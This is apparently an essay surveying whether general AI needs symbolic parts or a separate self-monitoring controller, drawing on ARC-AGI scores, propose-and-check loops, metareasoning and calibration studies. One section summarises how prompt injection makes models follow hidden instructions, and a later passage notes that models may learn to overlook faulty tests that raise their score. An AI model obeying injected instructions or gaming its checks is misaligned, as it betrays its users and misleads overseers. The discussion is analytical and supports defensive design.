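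None of the three is asking for a hand-designed monitor. Sutskever is looking for a better principle of learning, and if Jared Kaplan is right that algorithms have driven most recent progress, the large laboratories have been looking for one too. Some evidence also suggests that a system can go longer without continual changes to its weights than Sutton would expect. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that learn the rules of unfamiliar games by writing confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts into files, which they consult after their context has filled up. The agents scored 75.56% on a public leaderboard without any training on the test games. But the run lasted only nine hours, and such notes might not replace years of experience.

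### Adding rules and programs

Marcus's case for symbols goes back to experiments in the 1990s. Marcus trained a simple network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. Given 1111, the network answered 1110. The last digit had been 0 in every training example, and what the network had learned about copying the other digits did not carry over to it. The one-line program "output = input" copies odd numbers correctly because its variable can stand for any number. Marcus concluded that a mind needs operations on variables, and came to favour neurosymbolic systems, which combine learned networks with explicit rules, programs or logic.

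The experiment identified a weakness in the networks of its day, but it doesn't show that every network has it. Modern language models have a component called attention, which can copy a token from one place to another whatever the token is. Engineers designed attention, and training determines how the model uses it. So changing the network's design solved much of this problem without adding a set of rules.

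François Chollet proposes searching for programs. His test, ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids demonstrate a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. A program-searching system writes candidate programs, runs them on the demonstrations and keeps any that reproduce them all. With 50 basic operations and programs five steps long, there are 50⁵, or about 312 million, candidates. If a trained network narrows each step to its five most promising operations, only 3,125 remain. If the right operation is on the shortlist 95% of the time at each step, the search still contains the right program about 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

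Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, called the broader pattern a "refinement loop", in which a system keeps using feedback to improve its solution to one puzzle. They considered it the defining theme of the 2025 competition.

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested how far symbolic reasoning can go by itself. Their program, which contains no neural network, solved 13.33% of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with the learned system that had won the 2025 competition with about 24%, it reached 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard. The scores may come from different sets of puzzles, so the gain is only approximate. Learned systems have since scored higher than the combination. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a network with only 76 million weights, trained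 from scratch, scored 35.69%.

### The propose-and-check loop

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati accepts that language models produce good ideas but doesn't trust them to judge those ideas. The AAAI chapter on reasoning, which Kambhampati co-chaired, distinguishes plausible reasoning, which is often right, from formal reasoning, which guarantees a correct conclusion if the premises are true. Kambhampati's design, called LLM-Modulo, gets the guarantee from outside the model:

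1. The language model proposes a plan.
2. Conventional programs check it, for example by simulating every step and testing whether the plan reaches its goal.
3. If a check fails, the system sends the model a description of the fault.
4. The model revises the plan, and the loop continues until every check passes or the attempts run out.

A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer. Soundness matters most when right answers are rare. Suppose 20 of a model's 1,000 drafts are right, and the checker accepts all 20. If it also accepts 1% of the wrong drafts, about 10 errors get through and only two thirds of the accepted drafts are right. If it accepts 10% of the wrong drafts, that share falls to 17%. A model reviewing its own work is normally not a sound checker, which is why Kambhampati wants the checker to be a separate program.

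Kambhampati and colleagues tested the loop in 2024 on Blocksworld, a standard planning problem about stacking blocks. GPT-4 solved about a third of the problems by itself and 82% within 15 rounds of feedback. But when the researchers replaced the familiar words with meaningless ones and kept the logic the same, the full loop solved only about 10%. The checker can only reject bad plans, so the loop still depends on the model to produce a good one.

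Better training then produced much of the improvement that the loop had. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reported that o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1, solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones without an external checker. Even with a high success rate, the model couldn't guarantee that a particular plan was correct, and this is now the better argument for the loop.

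### Three mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics is a good test of these ideas, because a learned system can propose a proof and a conventional program can check it. Both sides cite AI's 2026 results in mathematics as support. Supporters of learning point out that trained networks found the arguments, while supporters of symbolic methods point out that a proof checker such as Lean makes a machine's proof trustworthy. How much the checker contributed varies greatly from one result to another.

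OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem showed that the equations for fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 agents worked on it. According to OpenAI's timetable, quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), the agents reached their resolution after about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it. By this account, the complete formal check came after the discovery. A trained model also did the translation, so the symbolic part was the final check of each step. People then had to confirm only that the formal statement matched the original problem.

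The origin of the idea is disputed. According to Willison, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on the problem for almost a year, with much help from AI, before a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI began its own effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved. Live Science reported that OpenAI denies having seen Buckmaster's work. If any of the central idea reached OpenAI's agents from people, the result would be weaker evidence of what a trained system can discover by itself, though the proof would be just as correct.

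An AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The conjecture was that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant, which is calculated from its derivatives, is a nonzero constant. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and its inverse sends (u, v) to (u − v², v). A map with a nonzero constant determinant refutes the conjecture if it sends two different points to the same place, because it then has no inverse. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. Ordinary algebra is enough for the check, so a proof checker adds little. Tao's point about brute force also counts against the idea that symbolic search could have found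 the counterexample without a learned guide.

The third result was about points in a plane. Four points can form at most five pairs that are exactly one unit apart, reaching five when they form two equilateral triangles with a shared side. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that for n points the largest possible number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's report at the time, whereas the Navier–Stokes proof was verified with Lean.

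None of this is much evidence that a system needs a symbolic component to have such ideas. Checking a finished proof lets other people know whether to believe it. This no more counts against learning "alone" than a journal's referees count against the ability of the mathematician who wrote the paper. It would be different if a checker had picked the right proof out of many drafts, as in the earlier example of the fifty. A checker can also supply rewards during training, so symbolic tools may have helped form an ability even if the system doesn't use them afterwards. Launching and coordinating 10,000 agents also takes hand-written software, so the Navier–Stokes result is little evidence of what a network can do by itself.

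People may also learn little from a correct proof. Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reports that mathematicians didn't think they were learning much from the Navier–Stokes solution. A proof checker can't help with this, because it checks only whether a proof is valid, not whether its ideas are useful elsewhere.

### What happened on ARC-AGI

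The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the ARC-AGI tests. According to Faisal, the best score on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in the 4 December 2026 results. Frieder's system, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, is an example of how current systems combine components. Several agents built on a trained language model work separately to write and test programs, and another agent inspects and revises their answers. Frieder found that no single component accounted for the system's performance.

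ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The Decoder reported that every frontier model scored below 1% at launch. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and found that models often understood what a single action did but formed a false picture of the game as a whole. LeCun's argument about world models would predict this weakness.

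The scores below are for two setups. The first is the organisers' standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The second is a version that uses the developer's own features for keeping earlier reasoning and condensing long histories.

| Model | Standard software | Developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | not given |
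| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

Memory makes a large difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. With the same two features turned on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. The weights were unchanged, so part of the apparent failure to reason came from losing earlier reasoning. The higher scores can be credited to learning alone only if this memory counts as part of the system rather than as outside help.

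How Astra played matters even more for the argument about symbols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model invented a compact, algebra-like notation for each game to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote search programs, including one for a maze and another for moving guards, and a program that compared its predictions with what happened. People supplied the means to run the code, but they didn't design the notation or the program that checked its predictions.

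Marcus can fairly say that Astra succeeded by manipulating symbols. He had already argued in a July 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, that models that call a code interpreter are neurosymbolic systems. Astra's notation supports the claim that general AI needs symbols, but not the separate claim that engineers have to build the symbolic part. Astra also wrote a program to check its own predictions, which counts against the view that such checks must come from a designer.

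### Which predictions held

LeCun made his clearest failed prediction on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. He said that a model trained on text, however powerful, would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody writes such things down. Language models were answering questions of this kind correctly within about a year.

LeCun also argued that long answers from a language model are bound to go wrong, because small risks compound as they do in the fifty-step task described earlier. With a 0.1% chance of error per token, an answer of 10,000 tokens stays correct only about 0.005% of the time. This calculation assumes that the model never recovers from a mistake. If it repairs 99% of its errors, the effective error rate falls to 0.001% per token and the chance of success rises to about 90%. Models trained to reason at length do recover from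 many of their mistakes, which is how they manage long proofs.

Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. Benchmark results show that it was badly wrong as a forecast that progress would stall. Its warnings about reliability have held up better, since language models still invent facts. Kambhampati was too pessimistic about planning, but he was right that a high success rate doesn't guarantee that any particular plan is correct.

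Chollet's record is more mixed. The ARC organisers expected AI to still need many more actions than people to work out an unfamiliar game. With its memory features on, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels and about half as many on average, and the organisers acknowledged that their hypothesis had failed. These counts do not fully measure efficiency as Chollet defined it in 2019, because his definition also takes account of a system's earlier training. Chollet was right that making pretrained models bigger would not solve ARC-AGI on its own. Models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly on the original puzzles in March 2026, and scores rose only when developers trained models to reason. Because that improvement came from a different kind of training, it supports LeCun, Sutton and Sutskever more than it supports anyone who wants a part that isn't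 learned.

The critics' broadest claim, that current methods will not reach general AI, is still open. ARC Prize (2025) said that new ideas were still needed, and the organisers don't consider Astra general AI, because the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Chollet told The Decoder that a true general AI would eventually solve ARC-AGI-3, but this doesn't imply that any system that solves it is a general AI. The Decoder's summary of the AAAI report lists weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning and memory of past events. Planning has improved greatly since then, but models in ordinary use still lack continual learning. The ARC Prize Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a system to invent new ideas instead of applying known ones.

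## The case for a separate mechanism that monitors the system's own behaviour

GPT-6 Astra wrote a program to check its own predictions in the ARC-AGI-3 games, although nobody had built such a check into it. Some researchers would instead give the system a separate component that monitors the rest of it and can change what it does, because they don't want to rely on a model picking up such habits. LeCun's configurator is one such proposal, but the main ideas are older and come from decision theory and the psychology of memory.

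### Two levels

The psychologists Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divide thinking into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which keeps a continually updated model of the object level. The meta level receives information about how the work is going, which they call monitoring, and can start, continue or stop the work, which they call control.

A student learning foreign words, for example, decides how well they need to know each word for next week's test, and studies it until they think they know it that well.

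Nelson and Narens exclude a part that monitors but cannot change anything, which they call "spylike". They also exclude two parts that inform each other as equals, like two department heads discussing their work, because neither controls the other.

Monitoring doesn't have to be accurate to be useful, but it can be very inaccurate. In an experiment by Nelson and a colleague, people could study each item for as long as they liked and were told to continue until they were sure they would recall everything. They later recalled 49% of the items. Either they badly misjudged what they knew or they didn't act on their judgement, so people are not a good example of reliable self-monitoring.

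This account defines the levels by how information flows, regardless of what they are made of. A single brain contains both levels, and under this account a single neural network could too.

### What further thought is worth

In 1991 the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed a rule for when a system should stop thinking and act. It uses the value of computation, which is the expected gain from thinking further before acting, less the cost of the thinking. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, give a formula that can be written as:

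VOC(c, b) = E[max U(a′ | b′) − max U(a | b)] − cost(c)

In this formula, b is what the system believes, c is a possible computation, and b′ is what the system would believe after running c. U(a | b) is the expected value of an action a given the beliefs b, and each "max" takes the value of the best available action. E averages over the beliefs the computation might lead to. The system runs the computation with the highest value and acts once no computation has a value above zero.

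Suppose a software agent has written a fix and must choose between installing it and going back to the old version. Installing it is worth 100 if the fix works and −100 if it doesn't, while the old version is worth 20. The agent gives the fix a 70% chance of working, so installing it is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40 on average. Reviewing the fix first would show whether it works but reduce the payoff by 10. The agent would then install it 70% of the time and go back 30% of the time, for an average of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76. That is 36 more than installing the fix without a review, so the value of the computation is 36 − 10 = 26, and the agent should review the fix.

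If the agent were 97% sure, installing the fix at once would be worth 94, and checking first would raise this only to 97.6 before subtracting 10 for the check. The agent should therefore act without checking. A less reliable check can still be worthwhile. At 70% confidence, a check that passes every working fix but also half of the faulty ones gives an average of 58 before the same subtraction, and its value is 8. But a check that could never change the agent's choice would have a value of −10, however much the agent learned from it.

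*Learning to select computations* (2017) uses a fuller definition of a computation's value, which also takes into account the computations that could follow. This matters when it takes two steps of reasoning to change a decision, because a rule that valued each step separately would end the reasoning too soon.

Estimating these values takes computation too. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, concluded that choosing the best sequence of computations is seldom useful, because the choice is often harder than the original problem. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), perfect metareasoning is likely to do worse than none in many settings where the basic reasoner is already good, because it reaches the same answer but takes more computation. A modest amount of metareasoning can do better than either. Chess programs, for example,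 have long used simple rules to limit how far they look ahead.

Russell and Subramanian preferred to ask which program does best on a given machine in a given environment. They wanted to judge an agent first by its actions, and left open whether it needs to think. By this standard, a separate monitor is justified only if it improves how the agent acts, and for some machines and tasks the best program won't have one.

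### A controller as a general design principle

In *Artificial Intelligence Needs Meta Intelligence*, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Chuprov, Lange and colleagues (2026) argue that metacognition, which they define as self-monitoring and resource allocation, should become a general design principle for AI. They say developers have only crude ways of deciding how much computation is enough. The amount of computation used to answer a question usually depends on practical matters such as cost, and training continues until the loss stops falling. A metacognitive system would instead judge how difficult each problem is and how much a mistake would matter, and allocate computation accordingly.

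They also expect that the system could notice inputs unlike its training data, reject suspicious ones, recalibrate itself when conditions change, and keep track of the quality of its reasoning for auditors. It would rely on cues, quick signals comparable to a person's feeling that an answer is right. The cues have to use few computing resources, or the monitoring will use more than it saves.

Chuprov and colleagues note that researchers have long considered metacognition a key to general intelligence, but base their own case for it on the rising cost of computation. That makes their claim easier to defend but less relevant to general AI, because a controller could reduce computation even if a system without one could do all the same things by using more.

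They express the trade-off as a quantity to minimise:

(1/N) Σ E[loss(xᵢ, f(xᵢ; cᵢ)) + α·cost(cᵢ)] + β‖π‖

For each of the N problems xᵢ that the system f handles, the controller π selects a mode cᵢ, such as a small or large model. The loss is the penalty for a bad answer, cost(cᵢ) measures the resources needed to run that mode, and ‖π‖ is the complexity or overhead of the controller itself. The weights α and β set how heavily resource use and controller complexity count relative to the loss, and E averages over the controller's choices, which may be partly random.

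Suppose 80% of questions are easy and 20% are hard. A cheap model costs $0.01 per question and gets only the easy ones right. An expensive model costs $0.15 per question and gets them all right. A controller adds $0.02 per question. The table gives the average total cost per question, including mistakes, for two prices of a wrong answer.

| Arrangement | Wrong answer costs $1 | Wrong answer costs $10 |
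|---|---|---|
| Always the cheap model | $0.210 | $2.010 |
| Always the expensive model | $0.150 | $0.150 |
| Controller that never misroutes | $0.058 | $0.058 |
| Controller that misroutes 10% of each kind | $0.086 | $0.266 |

When a mistake costs $1, the controller saves money as long as it misroutes fewer than about 32% of questions. When a mistake costs $10, the limit falls to about 4%, and the controller that misroutes 10% is worse than always using the expensive model. So the more serious the mistakes, the better the monitor has to be. A cautious controller that sends 30% of the easy questions to the expensive model but only 1% of the hard ones to the cheap model does better, with an average cost of about $0.111 even when mistakes cost $10.

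Leaving out the controller is the same as always using one mode with no overhead, so the best possible controller can't do worse than none. But developers still have to find a good one, and Chuprov and colleagues list where a controller is worth using as an open research question. They acknowledge that the models that supply its cues also make errors. They also cite a result that accurate error detection can make a classifier worse overall if the classifier has no good way to relabel what it rejects.

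### Objections to the controller

Supporters of scaling expect computation to become so cheap that managing it carefully won't matter. Chuprov and colleagues, who address this as the first of three opposing views, reply that reasoning about uncertainty should make a system more robust at any scale, and that saving computation still helps the environment and people with less money. The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, at least about cost. If the price of the expensive model in the example fell to $0.03, using it for everything would cost $0.03 per question, while even a perfect controller with the same overhead would cost $0.034. The claim about robustness would still hold if computation were cheap, but it needs separate evidence. Their evidence is an experiment on filtering out bad contributions to training in federated learning, where many computers train one model together.

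Another objection is that a system can generate several answers and check them afterwards, instead of predicting what a problem will need. Chuprov and colleagues answer that this wastes computation and is often impossible in real time or where safety is at stake. They are right about actions that nobody can undo. An agent that has deleted a customer's records can't fix the problem by checking afterwards. Their reply is weaker for mathematics and much of programming. A proof checker, for example, can reject forty-nine bad drafts, and only the computation is wasted.

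Some critics also point out that AI systems already manage their own resources under other names. Chuprov and colleagues largely agree, but answer that researchers are solving isolated problems with a separate method for each, and would progress faster with a shared theory and standard tests. They may well be right, but this is a claim about how to organise research, and in making it they concede that developers are already building such abilities without adopting metacognition as a principle.

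### The interruption reflex

The security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan reach a similar idea by considering how people manipulate AI systems. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (January 2026), they discuss prompt injection, in which a language model follows an instruction hidden in material it reads. They use the term broadly to include users who talk a model into breaking its own rules.

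Schneier and Raghavan imagine a customer at a drive-through restaurant who orders a burger and then tells the worker to hand over the contents of the cash drawer. A worker would refuse. People learn from experience whom to trust, they know what is normal in their job, and their employers train them in when to ask for approval. They also have what Schneier and Raghavan call an interruption reflex, which makes them stop acting automatically and think again when something seems off. A language model tends to carry on, partly because its training favours giving an answer over admitting ignorance and focuses on the average case, while security depends on the extremes.

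In Nelson and Narens's terms, the reflex needs monitoring to notice that something is wrong and control to stop the action. The reflex fails in people too, as in Schneier and Raghavan's example of a telephone scammer who posed as a police officer and persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search employees.

They suggest that an AI agent can probably have only two of three qualities: fast, smart and secure. A drive-through needs speed and security, so they would train its agent narrowly on food orders and have it pass everything else to a manager. This is sensible for a restaurant, but they offer no proof that the limit is general. If an agent paused for a minute over one request in a hundred, the average delay would be only 0.6 seconds. The agent would lose little speed if it could quickly recognise which requests needed the pause, but that is difficult, especially when an opponent is trying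 to make a request look ordinary.

Schneier and Raghavan admit that nobody knows how much of the weakness is inherent in language models and how much comes from training. They attribute the overconfidence and eagerness to please to training, and call the missing reflex an engineering deficiency. They don't know whether a model that receives trusted commands and untrusted text through the same channel can ever be immune. Their essay is a good argument for giving agents something like the reflex, but it doesn't establish that the reflex has to be a separate component, because better training could equally produce it.

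### Controllers in use

OpenAI tried a separate controller on a very large scale with GPT-5, released in August 2025. The system had a fast model, a slower model for harder problems, and a router that chose between them. According to the *GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals such as when users switched models and whether answers were correct. Fortune (2025) reports that many people blamed the router for the disappointing launch. According to *GPT-5 rollout updates*, on Simon Willison's Weblog, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the router had broken down for part of a day and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, in The Decoder, reports that OpenAI later removed the router for free users and those on the $5 plan, who then got the fast model by default. A faulty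 controller can make the whole system seem worse than the models in it, because it can keep users' questions from reaching the better model.

Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, had better results with a much simpler controller. They asked nine language models how confident they were before and after answering each question. The models were more accurate when they reported higher confidence, but they had monitoring with little control, like Nelson and Narens's spy, because they didn't consistently adjust how long they reasoned to match their confidence.

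Cao and colleagues added a control mechanism to Claude Sonnet 4.6. A small classifier, which they trained on the model's confidence scores for 100 separate problems, decided whether to accept an answer or request another attempt. For each new attempt, the model received its earlier answers and the reasons for doubting them, but not its earlier reasoning, which might have led it to repeat a mistake. If there were several attempts, another step chose between them without using the confidence scores, because those scores often couldn't identify the best attempt at a single problem.

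On 1,859 questions, the controller raised accuracy from 48.3% with a single attempt to 56.9%, and raised the average cost per question from $0.29 to $0.78. It was also more accurate and cheaper than the best method that always made four attempts, which reached 53.7% at $1.42 per question. Compared with a single attempt, each additional right answer cost about $5.70. Whether that is worth paying depends on the value of a right answer, as in Chuprov and colleagues' formula.

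### The Meta-Reasoning Agent

Researchers at Meta tested a more elaborate controller on longer tasks in September 2026. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, built an agent in which workers do the task and a controller decides what they should do next. A worker can be a single call to a language model or a coding agent that uses tools. The system stores all the workers' outputs, while the controller keeps only a short account of progress and looks up older results when it needs them. It repeats a cycle of four stages:

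1. Assess: the controller reviews new results and updates its account of progress.
2. Propose: it lists possible next steps, without being told how much of the budget remains.
3. Evaluate: it weighs those steps against the remaining budget and selects one.
4. Dispatch: it gives workers their instructions and the earlier results they need, or stops and submits a stored answer.

The evaluation stage resembles Russell and Wefald's rule, but the controller makes a rough judgement in words and doesn't calculate a value.

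Dahal and colleagues compared this agent with a version that had the same workers but chose each action in a single step, with access to the full history of the run. They allowed 100 model calls per problem on three reasoning benchmarks and 1,200 on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. These limits included the controller's calls. The table shows percentage scores, with direct control first and the Meta-Reasoning Agent second.

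| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO ProofBench-Advanced (mathematical proofs) | 82.7 → 91.3 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 78.0 → 80.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 77.5 → 84.2 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 |
| LongCoT-mini (long chains of reasoning) | 53.5 → 62.7 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 65.3 → 66.5 |
| ProgramBench | 46.9 → 48.7 | 63.7 → 71.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |

The separate controller did better in all twelve comparisons. Some of the gains are too small to mean much individually. For example, Opus 4.8's gain of 2.5 points on ARC-AGI-2 is three puzzles out of 120. But a gain in every comparison is unlikely to be luck.

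The controller could lower scores when the budget was smaller. On ProgramBench with 400 calls, Opus 4.8 scored 56.6% with the controller and 62.7% without it. This fits the theory that metareasoning is worthwhile only when its benefit outweighs the resources it uses. The controller also did worse on the chess problems in LongCoT-mini, apparently because it kept reconsidering answers that were already right.

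Part of the advantage came from working longer. With GPT-5.5 on ProgramBench, the direct version stopped after using only about 18% of its 1,200 allowed calls. But working longer doesn't explain the whole advantage. When the limit rose from 400 to 1,200 calls, the direct version of Opus 4.8 used roughly twice as many calls but gained only 2.6 points.

The controller often judged the work more accurately than the worker that produced it. On the proofs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the workers' confidence ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 55% of the time (chance is 50%), while the controller's verdicts did so 88% of the time. The same model played both roles, so moving the judgement to a separate process improved it without changing the weights. With GPT-5.5 on LongCoT-mini, there was almost no difference between the two.

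Dahal and colleagues changed several things at once, including the stages, the short account of progress and the access to memory, so we can't tell from their results which changes helped. They matched the number of calls but not the amount of text in each, so the two versions may have cost different amounts to run. They also didn't train either version for the job, and a model trained to direct its own long tasks might do as well without the four stages.

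### A distinct component or a trained-in ability

These results support using monitoring and control, but not the claim that people have to design the controller. Chuprov and colleagues explicitly allow the controller to have its own weights, trained along with the rest of the system. OpenAI trained its router, and Cao and colleagues fitted theirs to examples. Dahal and colleagues wrote the four stages and the instructions by hand, but a trained language model made all the judgements.

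Training can also teach a model to control how much it reasons, without a separate controller. De Sabbata and colleagues gave a language model a reward based on Russell and Wefald's value of computation. The reward is how much a line of reasoning raises the log-probability of the right answer, minus a penalty for each token. The model wrote four lines of reasoning for each question and was then trained to imitate those that scored above average. Their larger model, with 8 billion weights, used 32% fewer tokens than one trained with a standard method that rewards only correct answers, and scored 63.5% instead of 61.9%. The gain in accuracy is within the margin of error, but the reduction in tokens is substantial, and the model learned to write less on easy questions than on hard ones.

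Commercial systems have moved in the same direction. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it said it planned to merge both models and the router's functions into a single model. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, describes an "adaptive thinking" mode in which Claude decides whether and how much to think based on the complexity of the request. In Claude Opus 5.5 this mode is always on, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, though developers can still set the general level of effort.

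Conway-Smith (2026), in *Metacognitive Skill Learning*, argues that people improve their metacognition largely through practice, which gradually turns deliberate strategies into automatic ones. Yet Conway-Smith also says that engineers must build metacognition into AI explicitly because, unlike people, AI systems do not start with it. That doesn't follow, because a new network can't play chess or write English either, but it can learn both through training.

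The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) found no agreed definition of metacognition. Many researchers use the word for a model that simply reviews and revises its answer. If that is enough, reasoning models already have metacognition and don't need a separate component. The survey describes successes both with and without one. One group trained reasoning and control as separate parts, which improved accuracy and reduced repetitive reasoning. Another trained a single model to predict its own success rate and the length of its solutions, and its accuracy also improved.

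Both sides can therefore agree that a system benefits from monitoring itself, that this monitoring uses resources, and that training can supply much of it. They still disagree about whether the monitor should be a separate component with its own inputs, its own training and the power to stop the rest of the system. A separately trained controller would be compatible with machine learning alone, as defined here, but a hand-written rule for when to stop would not be if general AI depended on it.

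Developers can test and replace a separate monitor, and they can make its decisions to stop the system final. They can also reward it for catching errors, whereas a model rewarded for finishing tasks may learn to overlook a faulty test that raises its score. The monitor can work from a short summary instead of the long history that may have misled the model doing the task. But a summary can leave out the detail that would have revealed the mistake, and the monitor may share the model's false assumptions.

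Suppose a model makes 100 errors and its monitor misses 20% of them, leaving 20. If half of the errors come from a false belief that the monitor shares, and it misses all 50 of those as well as 20% of the rest, 60 remain. Using a second copy of the same model as the monitor would not remove the shared belief. Developers would have to train the monitor on different data or for a different purpose, which is a reason to train it separately but not to design its reasoning by hand.

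## How well trained models already know and predict their own behaviour

Whether general AI needs a separate monitor depends partly on how much self-monitoring ordinary training already produces. Without a dedicated component, language models have acquired a useful sense of when their answers are likely to be wrong, although most overstate their confidence. With extra training, but still no such component, they can also predict some of their own short answers. They are much less reliable at explaining why they did something, and they often fail to act on doubts they can report when asked.

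### Knowing when an answer is likely to be wrong

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. In an early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues found that their models gave well-calibrated scores to the options in various kinds of multiple-choice question, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). This calibration comes partly from pretraining, which rewards accurate probabilities. However, models are mostly overconfident when researchers ask them to state their confidence in words or numbers.

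A common measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers group a model's answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, and N is the total number of answers.

A model can have a calibration error of zero and still be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The ability to tell them apart is called sensitivity. One measure of it is the chance that the model gives higher confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

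Suppose three models each answer 75 out of 100 questions correctly.

| Model | Confidence and results | Calibration error | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on 50 questions (45 right), 60% on the other 50 (30 right) | 0 | 0.70 |
| B | 75% on all 100 (75 right) | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 99% on 50 questions (45 right), 90% on the other 50 (30 right) | 0.195 | 0.70 |

Models A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only A's confidence helps a user decide which answers to check. Model C is as sensitive as A but overconfident. A user can easily correct for this after learning that C's "99%" means 90% and its "90%" means 60%, but no such correction would help with model B.

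Cao and colleagues measured the sensitivity and calibration of nine models on 100 problems. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated its answers after giving them, its sensitivity was 0.745 and its calibration error was 0.112. Gemini 3 Flash was almost as sensitive (0.737), but its calibration error was 0.528. A small classifier that combined Gemini's confidence before and after answering reduced the error to 0.149.

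Gemma 4 had a more serious problem because its confidence before answering was close to guesswork, with a sensitivity of 0.534. The same kind of classifier reduced its calibration error to 0.044, lower than for either of the other two models, but raised its sensitivity to only 0.699. A low calibration error is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Sonnet 4.6 was the only one of the nine that met Cao and colleagues' standard on every measure.

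Sensitivity matters when a model can decline to answer. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) compared models' accuracy on all questions with their accuracy on the half they were most confident about. Accuracy improved more on that half for models whose confidence was a better guide to whether they were right, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Accuracy on that half still depended mainly on how good the models were at the task.

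Psychologists also ask whether a person's confidence is as informative as it could be, given how well that person does the task. Dai (2026), in *Rescaling confidence*, applied their measure, meta-d′, to language models. Meta-d′ measures how well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers, on the same scale as d′, which measures performance on the task itself. If the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 1, the confidence ratings use all the information behind the answers. A lower ratio means that some of that information is lost.

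Liu and colleagues report ratios of about 0.62 to 0.92 when models stated their confidence as a number, and 0.85 to 1.05 when researchers calculated it from token probabilities. The ranges come from different models and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but part of the loss seems to occur when models put their confidence into a number. On a scale from 0 to 100, more than three quarters of the models' ratings fell on three values, and a scale from 0 to 20 gave better results.

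Training models to reason has not clearly improved their sensitivity. Liu and colleagues describe one study in which long reasoning made models more accurate but worse at judging whether they were right, although that study covered only tasks with digits. In another, reasoning models were no better than others at predicting whether they would succeed. We would expect this if the reward depends only on the final answer. When developers added a reward for accurate self-assessment, models expressed their uncertainty more faithfully, so at least some of the weakness comes from what developers reward.

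### Predicting one's own behaviour

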